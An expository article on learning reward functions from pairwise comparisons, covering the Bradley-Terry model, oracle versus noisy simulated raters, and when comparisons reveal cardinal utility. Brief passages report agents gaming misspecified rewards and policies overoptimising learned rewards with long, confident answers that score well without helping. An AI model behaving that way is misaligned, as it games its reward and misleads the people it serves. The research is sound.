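# How errors in comparisons, or their absence, bias learned reward functions

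## Learning a reward from comparisons, and the simulated raters used to test it

Reward learning from comparisons is a method for giving an artificial agent a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Someone has to write the reward function, the rule that produces those numbers. This is much harder for a household robot or a chatbot than for a video game, where the score can serve as the reward. A poorly written function can encourage the wrong behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

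People who cannot specify what they want from a task can often still tell which of two attempts at it is better. The comparison method collects many such judgments, fits a reward function that would explain them, and then trains the agent on that function.

The rater is the person or program that makes the judgments. True utility, or gold reward, is the hidden score that measures how good an outcome really is. The learned reward, or proxy reward, is the function fitted to the rater's judgments. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, or a language model uses to choose its responses.

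### From pairs to a policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using simulated robots and Atari games. Its system runs three processes at the same time. In the first, a policy acts in the simulated world, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of a learned reward. In the second, a rater compares pairs of video clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The rater picks one, calls them equally good, or says that they cannot be compared, in which case the system discards the pair. In the third, a neural network that computes the learned reward is trained to fit all the answers so far. As the policy changes, its new behaviour provides new clips to compare.

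With language models, the items compared are usually two responses to the same prompt, and the learned reward is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single score.

Fitting requires an assumption about how a rater's utilities turn into answers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × (u(A) − u(B))), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

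Here u is utility and β, the rationality parameter, sets how strongly a difference in utility affects the answer. If A has utility 2 and B has utility 1, a rater with β = 1 picks A with probability logistic(1), about 73%, and errs 27% of the time. At the same β, the error rate is below 5% when the difference is 3 and close to 50% when it is 0.1. When β is zero, every answer is a coin toss. As β goes to infinity, the error rate goes to zero, however small the difference in utility.

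The formula depends only on differences between utilities, so adding ten to every utility changes nothing. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling all the utilities. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, therefore leave β out of their usual formula and let the scale of the reward absorb it. They note that this works only when the answers are not deterministic. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" for how people choose, in *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models.

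The learned reward is fitted by minimising cross-entropy. For each recorded comparison, the program takes the probability that the current learned reward gave to the rater's actual choice, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the loss. If the learned reward puts A one unit above B, the loss is 0.31 when the rater answers "A" and 1.31 when the rater answers "B". If the same pair comes up 100 times and the rater picks A in 73 of them, the total loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly one. A wider gap would reduce the loss on the 73 "A" answers but increase it on the 27 mistaken "B" answers, so the rater's mistakes determine the size of the gap.

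### Pushing on the learned reward

Reinforcement learning optimises a learned reward by changing the policy. Best-of-n sampling is simpler and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest learned reward. A larger n selects more strongly for whatever the learned reward favours.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has moved from where it began. It is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy was to produce each response than the old one. It is zero when the policies are identical, but it is not a true distance, because swapping the two policies changes the result. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 for the best of 1,000 responses and only about 10 for the best of 60,000. Gao, Schulman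 and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n does, so the measure is fair for comparisons within one method but poor for comparisons between the two.

Overoptimisation is the stage at which raising the learned reward further lowers true utility. The two rise together at first, but later the policy gains reward mostly where the learned reward is wrong. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because the policy does get better at earning the learned reward, but that reward was not quite the right target. The policy typically ends up giving long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone.

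A reward function learned from error-free comparisons can still be wrong. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, from a program that made no mistakes, and then let the agent optimise the learned reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The network had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips.

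A common way to limit overoptimisation is to subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that several training recipes for AI agents have dropped this penalty in 2026, and that rewards a program can verify, such as a passed test, are much less prone to overoptimisation than learned ones. Overoptimisation is still a problem for learned rewards, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* how large a KL budget a given number of comparisons can support.

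### Why researchers simulate the rater

Human labels can be cheap for a single experiment. The contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per comparison, and Christiano and colleagues put 5,000 labels at about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage, against $25 of computing. Costs rise with repetition, because each variant of a method produces its own behaviour and so needs its own labels, and plotting a curve takes dozens of variants. Aouad and colleagues used up to 300,000 comparisons, which would take 333 hours at four seconds each, and reading two chatbot responses takes longer than watching a two-second clip. Commercial prices are much higher. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes a typical contract for human data as costing around $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away.

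The other obstacle, which money would not remove, is that a learned reward has to be checked against the person's true utility, and nobody can observe that directly. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built around simulated raters with deliberate faults, gives this as a reason for using simulation. A researcher who writes the utility function herself can use it to produce the labels, hide it during learning, and then score the resulting policy with it. Without a known utility function, overoptimisation would be very hard to detect, since the learned reward keeps rising throughout.

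In control tasks, the hidden function is usually the task's built-in reward. For language models, it is typically a large reward model, called the gold reward model, that stands in for human preferences. In both cases, the function is the true reward only by stipulation. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), the gold reward model agreed with the human choice in only about 75% of pairs on two standard test sets. Such a model can still be used to test how well a method recovers a known target, but its disagreement with human choices limits what the results show about people.

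### Four ways to answer a comparison

After choosing a utility function, the experimenter must still decide how the simulated rater uses it. The rater is like a person judging which of two suitcases is heavier, with weight in the role of utility.

An oracle rater always chooses the option with the higher true reward, however small the difference. Its choice shows only which option has the higher reward, not how much higher.

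A Boltzmann-noisy rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with a finite β, so it makes more errors when the two options are closer in reward. Someone comparing two suitcases by lifting one in each hand errs in a similar way. He will hardly ever confuse 8 kilos with 25, but he is nearly guessing between 20 kilos and 20.3.

With flip noise, the simulated rater correctly identifies which option has the higher reward, but records the wrong choice with a fixed probability, such as one in twenty. The error is equally likely whether the two rewards are far apart or nearly equal.

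Systematic error depends on what is being compared and does not average out. Someone who judges weight by eye will think a bulky case of pillows is heavier than a small case of books, and will give the same wrong answer every time they are asked.

A single function can describe all of these simulated raters. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a non-expert rater as an oracle plus a noise function N, which gives the probability that the correct label is reversed for each pair. N is zero everywhere for an oracle rater and constant for a rater with flip noise. For a Boltzmann-noisy rater, N depends only on the utility gap. It is one half when the gap is zero and shrinks as the gap grows. Under systematic error, N depends on other features of the pair, such as a detail that is hard to notice in the clip. N can then exceed one half for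 some pairs, and for those pairs most answers are wrong and more labels make the wrong answer look more certain.

Here, an oracle rater is one whose labels contain no errors. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* calls its scoring model an "oracle reward model", but the labels it uses for training are Bradley-Terry samples from that model's scores and contain many errors.

### A formula that expects errors, and labels without any

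The Bradley-Terry fit assumes a rater who makes mistakes, more often on close calls, but the usual test uses a simulated rater who never does. This mismatch was already pronounced in the 2017 experiments. Christiano and colleagues thought the plain formula underestimated human error, because its error rate approaches zero as the reward gap grows. At a gap of ten, with β at one, it predicts one mistake in about 22,000 answers, and people slip more often than that even when the choice is obvious. So the researchers fitted a model that assumed "a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random". A random answer is right half the time, so this adds 5% flip noise to the Bradley-Terry errors.

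Many of their tests, however, used what they called a synthetic oracle, which immediately chose whichever segment earned the higher reward in the underlying task. When both segments earned nothing, as often happens in games where points are rare, it reported a tie. The algorithm allowed for two kinds of error, but these labels contained neither. The researchers also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time to see what each contributed, but they do not report removing the 10% assumption, so the results do not show whether it helped or hurt.

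The same experiments also used human raters, giving a first idea of how well the oracle simulates them. On the simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, they did about as well or slightly worse, often matching a run with 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback could not get past the first level. But human labels sometimes worked better than the oracle's. Contractors were told to prefer a four-legged robot that was standing upright, and in the racing game Enduro they tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars. Both preferences guided the agent better than the official reward did. Each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic curves average three or five, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The larger ones suggest that human raters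 differ from the oracle by more than random noise.

Some studies still use oracle labels, which always mark the response with the higher gold score as preferred. Gao and colleagues used them but called them miscalibrated, because they omit the gold model's confidence. They had also tried sampling labels from the gold model's probabilities and found the results noisier. That is a sensible reason to prefer oracle labels when studying how a curve's shape changes as the reward model grows. Four years later, Aouad and colleagues used the same rule for their main experiments, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses both an oracle label and a noisy one.

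Aouad and colleagues also ran a version in which a simulated noisy rater labeled the comparisons according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which is also the standard formula for fitting the reward. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the oracle's. The exact share depends on the units of the gold model's scores, since stretching the scores would act like a higher β and lower it.

For the earlier pair with utilities 2 and 1, an oracle rater picks A in all 100 comparisons, and would do the same if the utilities were 1.01 and 1. Because no label favors B, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the fitted gap widens, from 0.31 per label at a gap of one to 0.05 at three and less than 0.0001 at ten. No finite gap is the best fit, and the labels are identical whether the true difference in utility is 1 or 0.01.

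## What perfect and noisy comparisons can reveal about utility

Giving the same label to a utility gap of 1 and a gap of 0.01 does no harm if the agent only has to pick the best of several known outcomes, because it only needs their order. It can do harm when an action has uncertain results, or when the agent must accept a loss in one place to make a gain in another, because those decisions depend on the sizes of the gaps.

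Economists call a utility function ordinal if any increasing transformation of it would do equally well. They call it cardinal if the only changes allowed are multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. If three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 10, changing these to 0, 9 and 10 keeps the order but makes the middle outcome nearly as good as the best one. Changing them to 5, 7 and 25 (doubling and adding five) keeps the upper gap nine times as large as the lower one.

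For much of the twentieth century, most economists thought that choices could reveal only an ordinal utility function, which ranks options. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, trace this view to Vilfredo Pareto and his followers, who found that they needed only a ranking of baskets of goods to explain consumer demand. If a shopper takes coffee rather than tea, an observer learns which the shopper prefers, but apparently not how strongly. This argument is much weaker if the shopper sometimes takes tea, because how often they do so may indicate the strength of their preference.

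### What a rater's errors add

Suppose an oracle rater and a Boltzmann-noisy rater with β = 1 each compare the three outcomes many times. This is how often each picks the better one:

| Pair | Utility gap | Oracle rater | Boltzmann-noisy rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 1 | 100% | 73% |
| 10 against 1 | 9 | 100% | 99.988% (one error in about 8,100) |
| 10 against 0 | 10 | 100% | 99.995% (one error in about 22,000) |

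The oracle's column would be the same for any three utilities in that order. The noisy rater's column gives back the gaps, because the Bradley-Terry formula also runs backwards:

u(A) − u(B) = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of comparisons in which the rater picks A. At 73%, the odds are 2.72 to 1 and their logarithm is 1. At one error in 8,104, the odds are 8,103 to 1 and their logarithm is 9. The two gaps should add up to the one in the last row, and they do, which also gives the experimenter a check on the model. If β is unknown, the formula still gives the ratio of the gaps, 1 to 9, and a cardinal function needs no more than that.

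Errors in comparisons help reveal the size of a utility gap only if their frequency depends on that gap. If every label instead had a 5% chance of being flipped, every row of the table would read 95%, and the labels would again show only the order of the options.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed measuring the gap between two items by how often people get the comparison wrong. He suggested that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and that the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions vary by the same amount for every item, the distance between two items is √2 × x, where x is the number of standard deviations on a normal curve that corresponds to the proportion of times people choose one over the other. If they choose one item 73% of the time, the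 distance is 0.87. The Bradley-Terry model does the same with a logistic curve.

The economist Gerard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) later gave conditions under which choice probabilities determine a cardinal utility function even if the shape of the curve is unknown. If the error rate depends only on the utility gap, two pairs with equal error rates have equal gaps, and with outcomes at every level of utility, these equalities determine the whole scale. Three outcomes are too few, so without the curve, 73% and 99.988% show only that the upper gap is larger.

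### How many comparisons a large gap needs

When errors are rare, a sample of comparisons may contain none. If the noisy rater compares the outcomes worth 10 and 1 a thousand times, there is an 88% chance that it makes no errors and its labels match an oracle's. The experimenter would still learn that the gap is large, since at β = 1 any gap below about 5.8 would produce at least one error in a thousand with 95% probability, but could not distinguish a gap of 9 from a gap of 90. A single error would give an estimate of 6.9, well below the true gap of 9. It takes about 24,000 comparisons of this pair to have a 95% chance of seeing any error.

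A hundred comparisons are enough to estimate the gap of 1 with a standard error of about 0.23. Estimating the gap of 9 with the same precision takes about 160,000. Intermediate outcomes greatly reduce that number. With eight more outcomes, worth 2, 3 and so on up to 9, the experimenter could measure nine gaps of 1 and add them, and about 8,100 comparisons in total would give the same precision. Thurstone built scales this way, from items close enough together for people to confuse them.

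Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, give general bounds for the problem. Their upper bound on the squared error of a Bradley-Terry estimate contains the factor (e^B + e^−B)⁴, where B is the furthest any utility can lie from the average and β is 1. This factor is about 91 when B is 1 and about 485 million when B is 5. The upper bound is a worst-case guarantee, and their lower bound does not grow with B, so the actual error may be far smaller. They attribute the growth in their bounds for Thurstone's model to the difficulty of estimating very small probabilities, as in the example.

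Simulating a rater with finite β does not guarantee that a data set contains usable cardinal information. If most pairs in the test differ by ten units of utility, a few thousand Boltzmann-noisy labels will be almost indistinguishable from an oracle's.

### A gamble that perfect labels cannot settle

Knox and colleagues constructed a small task in which the missing information changes the best action. An agent can take a safe action, which earns 0, or a risky one, which wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it earns 0.5 on average. An oracle rater who compares the possible results ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss.

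If the win is 9 instead of 11, the ranking is the same, but the risky action now loses 0.5 on average and the safe action is better. A reward function with a win of 9 fits the labels as well as the true one does, however many labels there are. This proves their Theorem 3.2, which states that the reward function is not always identifiable when a rater compares segments by total reward and makes no errors. The theorem holds even under their lenient standard for identifiability, which requires the learned reward to lead to the same optimal policies as the true one but allows its numbers to be quite different.

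The failure can also occur without randomness. In Knox and colleagues' other proof, an agent can either fail at once or take a longer route to the end. Suppose that failing gives a reward of −10 and the longer route consists of two steps that give −4 each. The route totals −8, so the agent should take it. If each step gave −6 instead, the route would total −12 and failing at once would be better. A rater who compares single steps prefers an ordinary step to the failing one in both cases. Comparing two-step segments would distinguish the two cases, but for any fixed segment length, Knox and colleagues show how to build a longer task in which the same problem occurs.

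Boltzmann noise would make the value of the win identifiable in principle. In 100,000 comparisons of the win with the safe result at β = 1, the rater would make about 12 errors if the win were worth 9, and fewer than two if it were worth 11. With a less reliable rater, at β = 0.1, the error rates would be 29% and 25%, and a thousand comparisons would usually be enough to tell the two values apart.

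Even with this noise, comparisons between segments of the same length cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to every reward, because both totals change by the same amount. That constant can change the best policy. If every step in a task earns −1 until the agent reaches a goal, the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step earn +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues found that this problem had "arisen dramatically" in their own experiments. Researchers can avoid it by making every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did.

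### What each kind of comparison leaves undetermined

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out more generally, for each kind of data, which changes to the reward function would leave an unlimited supply of that data unchanged. Nobody can use the data to recover the features of the reward function that those changes alter.

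One such change is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole episode, the additions cancel except for the number at the starting state. If every starting state has the same number, the total for every episode changes by the same amount, so comparing whole episodes cannot reveal the shaping. Potential shaping is harmless for an agent that will act in the same environment, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

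| What the rater compares | Errors | What unlimited data leave undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches of behaviour of any length | Boltzmann | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Whole episodes | Boltzmann | Potential shaping; rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Stretches of behaviour of any length | None | Always the overall scale and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, every change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
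| Whole episodes | None | At least the overall scale, potential shaping and unreachable steps |
| Lotteries over whole episodes | None | The overall scale, potential shaping and unreachable steps |

The top row doesn't contradict the problem of the added constant, because the two results cover different comparisons. Skalse and colleagues allow the rater to compare stretches of different lengths, even one step against none, and an added constant affects those comparisons.

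A noisy rater's comparisons thus reveal more about the reward function than a perfect rater's. Skalse and colleagues also find that most kinds of data leave only ambiguity that is harmless when computing an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they reveal only an ordering, which is not enough to choose the best action when results are uncertain.

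These results assume unlimited data, in which every pair is compared repeatedly, and a rater whose errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noise relies "very heavily" on both assumptions, and that many other kinds of noise would not provide it. They also expect real raters to depart from the formula, so the table is not a reason to prefer careless raters.

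### Cardinal information without errors

An oracle rater's comparisons can still support cardinal conclusions if the utilities of different outcomes are related. In the three-outcome example they are not, since each utility is a separate unknown.

The most common way to tie the utilities of different items together is to assume that utility is linear in known features. Suppose that a rater compares travel routes, and that their utility depends only on minutes and pounds, each with a fixed weight. If the rater pays £3 to save ten minutes but refuses to pay £5, a pound is worth between 2 and 3.3 minutes to them. Further questions at prices in between can narrow this range as far as the experimenter likes, so error-free labels can determine everything about the utility function except its overall scale. This works only if the items share features. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) point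 out in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a linear model can also describe items with no features in common, by giving each item its own feature and weight. Perfect comparisons then reveal only the order of the items. A neural network is somewhere between these cases. It generalises from one outcome to another, so some of the differences in utility it learns will come from how it generalises rather than from the labels.

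Adding rewards over several steps has a similar effect. For example, if each step of an eleven-step segment produces one of the three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10, an oracle rater prefers eleven 1s to one 10 and ten 0s, because 11 is more than 10. The same rater prefers one 10 and ten 0s to nine 1s and two 0s. Together, these preferences show that the gap from the bottom outcome to the top one is between nine and eleven times the gap from the bottom to the middle. This is why the third row of the table covers such a range. Perfect labels leave only the scale undetermined when an environment has enough combinations to compare, but they leave much more undetermined when it has few.

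The classic way to obtain a cardinal utility function is to have people compare lotteries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that someone whose preferences between lotteries obey a few axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. If three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10 to a rater, the rater should prefer a lottery between the best and worst outcomes to the middle outcome for certain once the probability of the best passes 0.1. That switching point places the middle outcome a tenth of the way from the worst to the best. Baccelli and Mongin call this utility only relatively cardinal, because the expected-utility formula fixes the gaps, and the exponential of expected utility would represent the same preferences between lotteries equally well. This matters little for reinforcement learning, since the agent maximises expected reward anyway. The practical drawback is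 that raters must judge probability distributions, whereas the usual interface shows them two clips or two responses.

A rater can also weigh the possible outcomes before answering. In the regret model of Knox and colleagues, the rater judges a segment by how far its actions fell short of the best available ones, ignoring good and bad luck. When winning the gamble yields 11, this rater approves of taking it even in a segment where the agent loses, and so ranks both risky results above the safe one. If winning yields only 9, the rater ranks the safe result first, so the labels change when the best action changes. Knox and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that comparisons by regret, with or without errors, identify the reward function up to changes that don't affect the optimal policies. This result also holds with the added constant and an unknown discount factor.

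But the regret model assumes that the rater can recognise good decisions and knows the odds well enough to separate skill from luck. A simulated rater can do this easily, because the experimenter can compute the optimal policy from the hidden reward, but a person new to the task may not be able to. Knox and colleagues also studied how well the model predicts human answers.

### When a less accurate rater is more useful

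If errors carry information about gaps, it may be worth choosing a rater who makes more of them. Barnett and colleagues turned this idea into a method for selecting raters. They assume that the raters share one reward function but differ in β, and that the system knows each rater's β. The system keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Before each question, it calculates which rater's answer would, on average, bring that distribution closest to the truth, and asks that rater.

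The distribution provably converges on the true reward function if every β is positive and finite. The proof does not hold for an oracle rater, because any two reward functions that rank two items the same way predict the same answer with certainty.

In their experiment, the system had to learn how much cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness matter in a restaurant. It asked 100 questions about randomly generated pairs of restaurants, choosing among 21 simulated raters whose rationality, β, was spaced evenly from 0 to 4. The researchers repeated this 100 times with different true weights. Choosing the rater whose answer was expected to be most informative gave more accurate estimates than always asking the most rational rater, choosing at random, or always asking the rater with β = 1. The system tended to begin with high-β raters, whose answers quickly show which item is better. As its uncertainty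 shrank, it moved to raters with lower β, whose errors helped it estimate how much better the item is.

If β is known, comparisons measure a utility gap Δ most precisely when the rater is wrong about 8% of the time. Each answer carries statistical information (the Fisher information) about Δ equal to β²p(1 − p), where p = logistic(βΔ). This is zero when β is zero and falls back towards zero as β grows large. It peaks when βΔ is about 2.4, which corresponds to the 8% error rate. For the gap of 9 in the three-outcome example, the best β is about 0.27. A rater with that β would need about 3,600 comparisons to reach the precision that takes 160,000 at β = 1.

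The advantage depends on knowing β, however, since a lower β raises the error rate just as smaller gaps would. Barnett and colleagues list assuming a known, constant β among their limitations, along with assuming linear rewards and no systematic error. A real rater who makes more mistakes may well be tired or misinformed, and errors from either cause don't become steadily less frequent as the gap widens. Their work does show that a rater's accuracy is a poor measure of how much a test can recover from the rater's labels.

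### Does the error rate measure importance?

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) challenges the approach of inferring utility gaps from comparison errors. Whitfill and Slocum first prove a result much like Theorem 3.2, with prompts to a language model in place of the results of a gamble. For example, model A may give the better response to one prompt and model B to another. Two developers may agree about which response is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would produce identical ordinal data, so any training algorithm would give them the same model, which would be the wrong model for one of them.

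The proof assumes that each label records only which response is better, so it does not rule out recovering utility gaps from error rates. Whitfill and Slocum argue against that idea separately, using two hypothetical comparisons. In one, the responses differ only in an obvious spelling error. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Raters would choose correctly almost every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign the two improvements about the same value, even though the medical one matters far more.

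If errors followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the medical comparison would have a much lower error rate than the spelling one, but it would take a great many labels to see the difference. More labels wouldn't solve the whole problem, because how often people get a comparison right depends on how easy the difference is to notice, and an important difference may be hard to notice. For example, a subtle error in a drug dose could fool more raters than a misspelled word.

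Thurstone's early companion article, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, addresses a version of this problem. It argues that people notice equal differences equally often only if the items are equally ambiguous. In Thurstone's full formula, the distance between two items equals x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂), where σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the impression of each item varies and r is the correlation between the variations. Suppose two items are one unit apart and r = 0. If both have σ = 1, people pick the better one 76% of the time. If one item's σ is raised to 3, they pick the better one only 62% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model has no term for ambiguity, so it would fit a smaller gap to the more ambiguous pair.

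Whitfill and Slocum also object that real data sets usually contain only one label for each pair of responses, which is too few to compute a frequency. This is a serious problem when outcomes are unrelated, but less so when a model learns from features that many pairs share. The restaurant experiment drew a new random pair for every question and still recovered the weights. How far a large reward model can do the same depends on whether it treats the right pairs as similar.

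Their remaining argument is weaker. They measured preference strength directly and found that the values did not follow a logistic distribution, which they take as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But that model uses a logistic curve for the noise in judging a given pair. It doesn't restrict how the utility gap between options varies from one pair to the next, which depends on which pairs the researchers collect.

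### Measuring the strength of a preference

Raters could give scores instead of comparing pairs, but the usual objection is that people are bad at scoring. Shah and colleagues tested this with seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site, with 100 people for each task. Some people gave numbers, which the researchers turned into comparisons, and others compared pairs directly. Direct comparisons had fewer errors on all seven tasks and took less time. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for comparisons derived from numbers.

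Whitfill and Slocum asked raters to compare two responses and state how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one with the other. Five raters gave more than 25,000 such judgments and reported that each took about 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary label. The training algorithm then fits the difference in reward between the two responses to the stated amount, whereas the standard method fits it to the rater's choice.

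One of their experiments compared oracle labels with exact reward differences in a fairly ordinary language-model setup. It used a reward model as the true utility and trained a language model either on the sign of each reward difference, which is the label an oracle would give, or on the exact difference. Training on exact differences increased mean true reward over the starting model by 50% more than training on oracle labels did. The experiment did not include Boltzmann-noisy labels, so it leaves open how much of this gap such errors would have closed.

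The results with human prices were more modest. On new pairs, the model trained on prices favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for the model trained on choices. Weighting the pairs by price widened the gap, to 56.7% against 52.8%. The price-trained model did worse on matters of style. One would roughly expect these results from a method that puts more weight on avoiding mistakes on higher-priced pairs.

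Other researchers look for ways to infer the strength of a preference without asking raters for more information. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by a signal such as response time, since people tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. Some raters are slower than others, so the method ranks each person's answers separately, then trains the reward model to give higher-ranked comparisons larger reward gaps. It uses only the order of the signals, so it doesn't need a conversion from seconds to utility. The idea has a precedent in economics, where Franz Alt derived a cardinal function in the 1930s from judgments about which of two differences in utility is larger (Baccelli and Mongin).

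In simulations, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of the standard method with 61% to 83% of the data. Its advantage was largest when both the choices and the response times were free of noise. This fits the theory, because response times provide information that perfect choices lack.

Real response times gave no useful signal on a data set of human judgments about chatbot responses, perhaps because the raters also had to fill in justifications and other ratings. The raters' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 percentage points on a standard test of reward models, which could easily be chance. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair added 3 points. But agreement is also a frequency of choice, measured across people instead of across repeated answers from one person. The most successful signal was thus close to Thurstone's, and it is open to the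 same objection about differences that are hard to notice.

Kaufmann and colleagues also provide a measure of whether a learned reward has captured the gaps between utilities. Their Pearson distance correlation takes random pairs of outcomes and measures how closely the sizes of the learned gaps follow the sizes of the true ones. Accuracy on new comparisons doesn't show this. If the outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10 have learned rewards of 0, 9 and 10, every comparison is right, yet the correlation between the learned and true gaps over the three pairs is about −0.3. The measure requires known utilities, so it suits simulations better than human data. It is worth reporting alongside accuracy when testing whether a method recovers cardinal utility.

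## What happens when the standard model is fitted to perfect labels

For unrelated outcomes, an oracle rater's labels give only an order. A learned reward still has to give each outcome a number, so the fitting procedure determines how far apart the numbers are. Those distances depend on settings that have nothing to do with the rater, such as how long training lasts.

### Why no finite best fit exists

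Suppose an oracle rater compares each pair of outcomes once, where the three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10. If the learned reward scores the better outcome in a pair higher by g, the label for that pair adds log(1 + e^−g) to the loss. This amount is positive for every finite g and shrinks as g grows.

If the learned rewards rank every pair correctly, doubling them all preserves the ranking, doubles every gap, and reduces every term in the loss. This is true of any finite set of correctly ordered rewards, so none can be the best fit. Rewards that get a pair wrong can't be the best fit either, because a wrong pair adds at least 0.69 to the loss, while correctly ordered rewards with wide enough gaps bring the total loss arbitrarily close to zero.

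| Learned rewards (worst, middle, best) | Gaps | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.753 |
| −2, 0, 2 | 2 and 2 | 0.272 |
| −5, 0, 5 | 5 and 5 | 0.013 |
| 0, 1, 10 (the true utilities) | 1 and 9 | 0.313 |

The last two rows have the same range, but the true utilities have 23 times the loss of the evenly spaced rewards. Nearly all of the true utilities' loss comes from the narrow gap between the two lower outcomes, and moving the middle outcome up reduces that loss. A Boltzmann-noisy rater would prefer the lowest outcome to the middle one 27% of the time, and this move would increase the loss on those answers, but an oracle rater never gives them.

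A finite best fit exists exactly when, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group loses at least one comparison to the other. Kaufmann and colleagues trace this classical condition to a 1957 article by the mathematician L. R. Ford. If some group never loses to the rest, adding the same amount to the reward of every member leaves the gaps inside the group unchanged and widens every gap between the group and the rest. Each repetition of this step lowers the loss further, so no finite rewards minimize it.

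An oracle rater's labels always violate this condition. The best item never loses, the best two never lose to the others, and so on down the ranking, so every gap in the ranking grows without limit.

The fit can also fail when the rater is noisy. If a Boltzmann-noisy rater with β = 1 compares each pair of the three outcomes 1,000 times, there is an 84% chance that the best outcome never loses. Its reward then has no finite best-fitting value, but the gap between the other two stays finite because the rater misorders them 27% of the time.

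Contradictory labels can satisfy the condition in only part of the ranking. Suppose a rater compares all ten pairs of five outcomes, worth 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10, and ranks every pair correctly except that the outcome worth 1 beats the one worth 9. The three middle outcomes now form a loop, each beating one of the other two and losing to the other. Because of this one wrong label, the best fit gives all three the same reward, even though their true values differ by up to 8, while the top and bottom outcomes move ever further away.

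### Adding a penalty on large rewards

The usual way to stop the fitted rewards from growing without bound is to penalize large ones. Adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards to the loss does this, and the problem then has exactly one solution.

For the three outcomes, symmetry gives its form. Reversing the order of the outcomes and changing the sign of every reward produces the same problem again, so the solution must be (−a, 0, a). Raising the best outcome's reward slightly reduces the loss at a rate of logistic(−a) from its comparison with the middle outcome and logistic(−2a) from its comparison with the worst. It increases the penalty at a rate of λa. These balance when

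λa = logistic(−a) + logistic(−2a).

| λ | Learned rewards | Error rate they imply for neighbouring outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.59, 0, 0.59 | 36% |
| 0.1 | −1.76, 0, 1.76 | 15% |
| 0.01 | −3.39, 0, 3.39 | 3.3% |
| 0.001 | −5.25, 0, 5.25 | 0.5% |

The rater made no errors in any of these cases. The penalty alone determines the scale, and the two fitted gaps are equal in every row, although their true ratio is 1 to 9.

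The number of labels also affects the scale. With λ = 0.1, ten identical labels for each pair give the same solution as one label each with λ = 0.01, so the learned gaps nearly double even though the extra labels add no information. An experimenter could easily mistake the widening gaps for learning.

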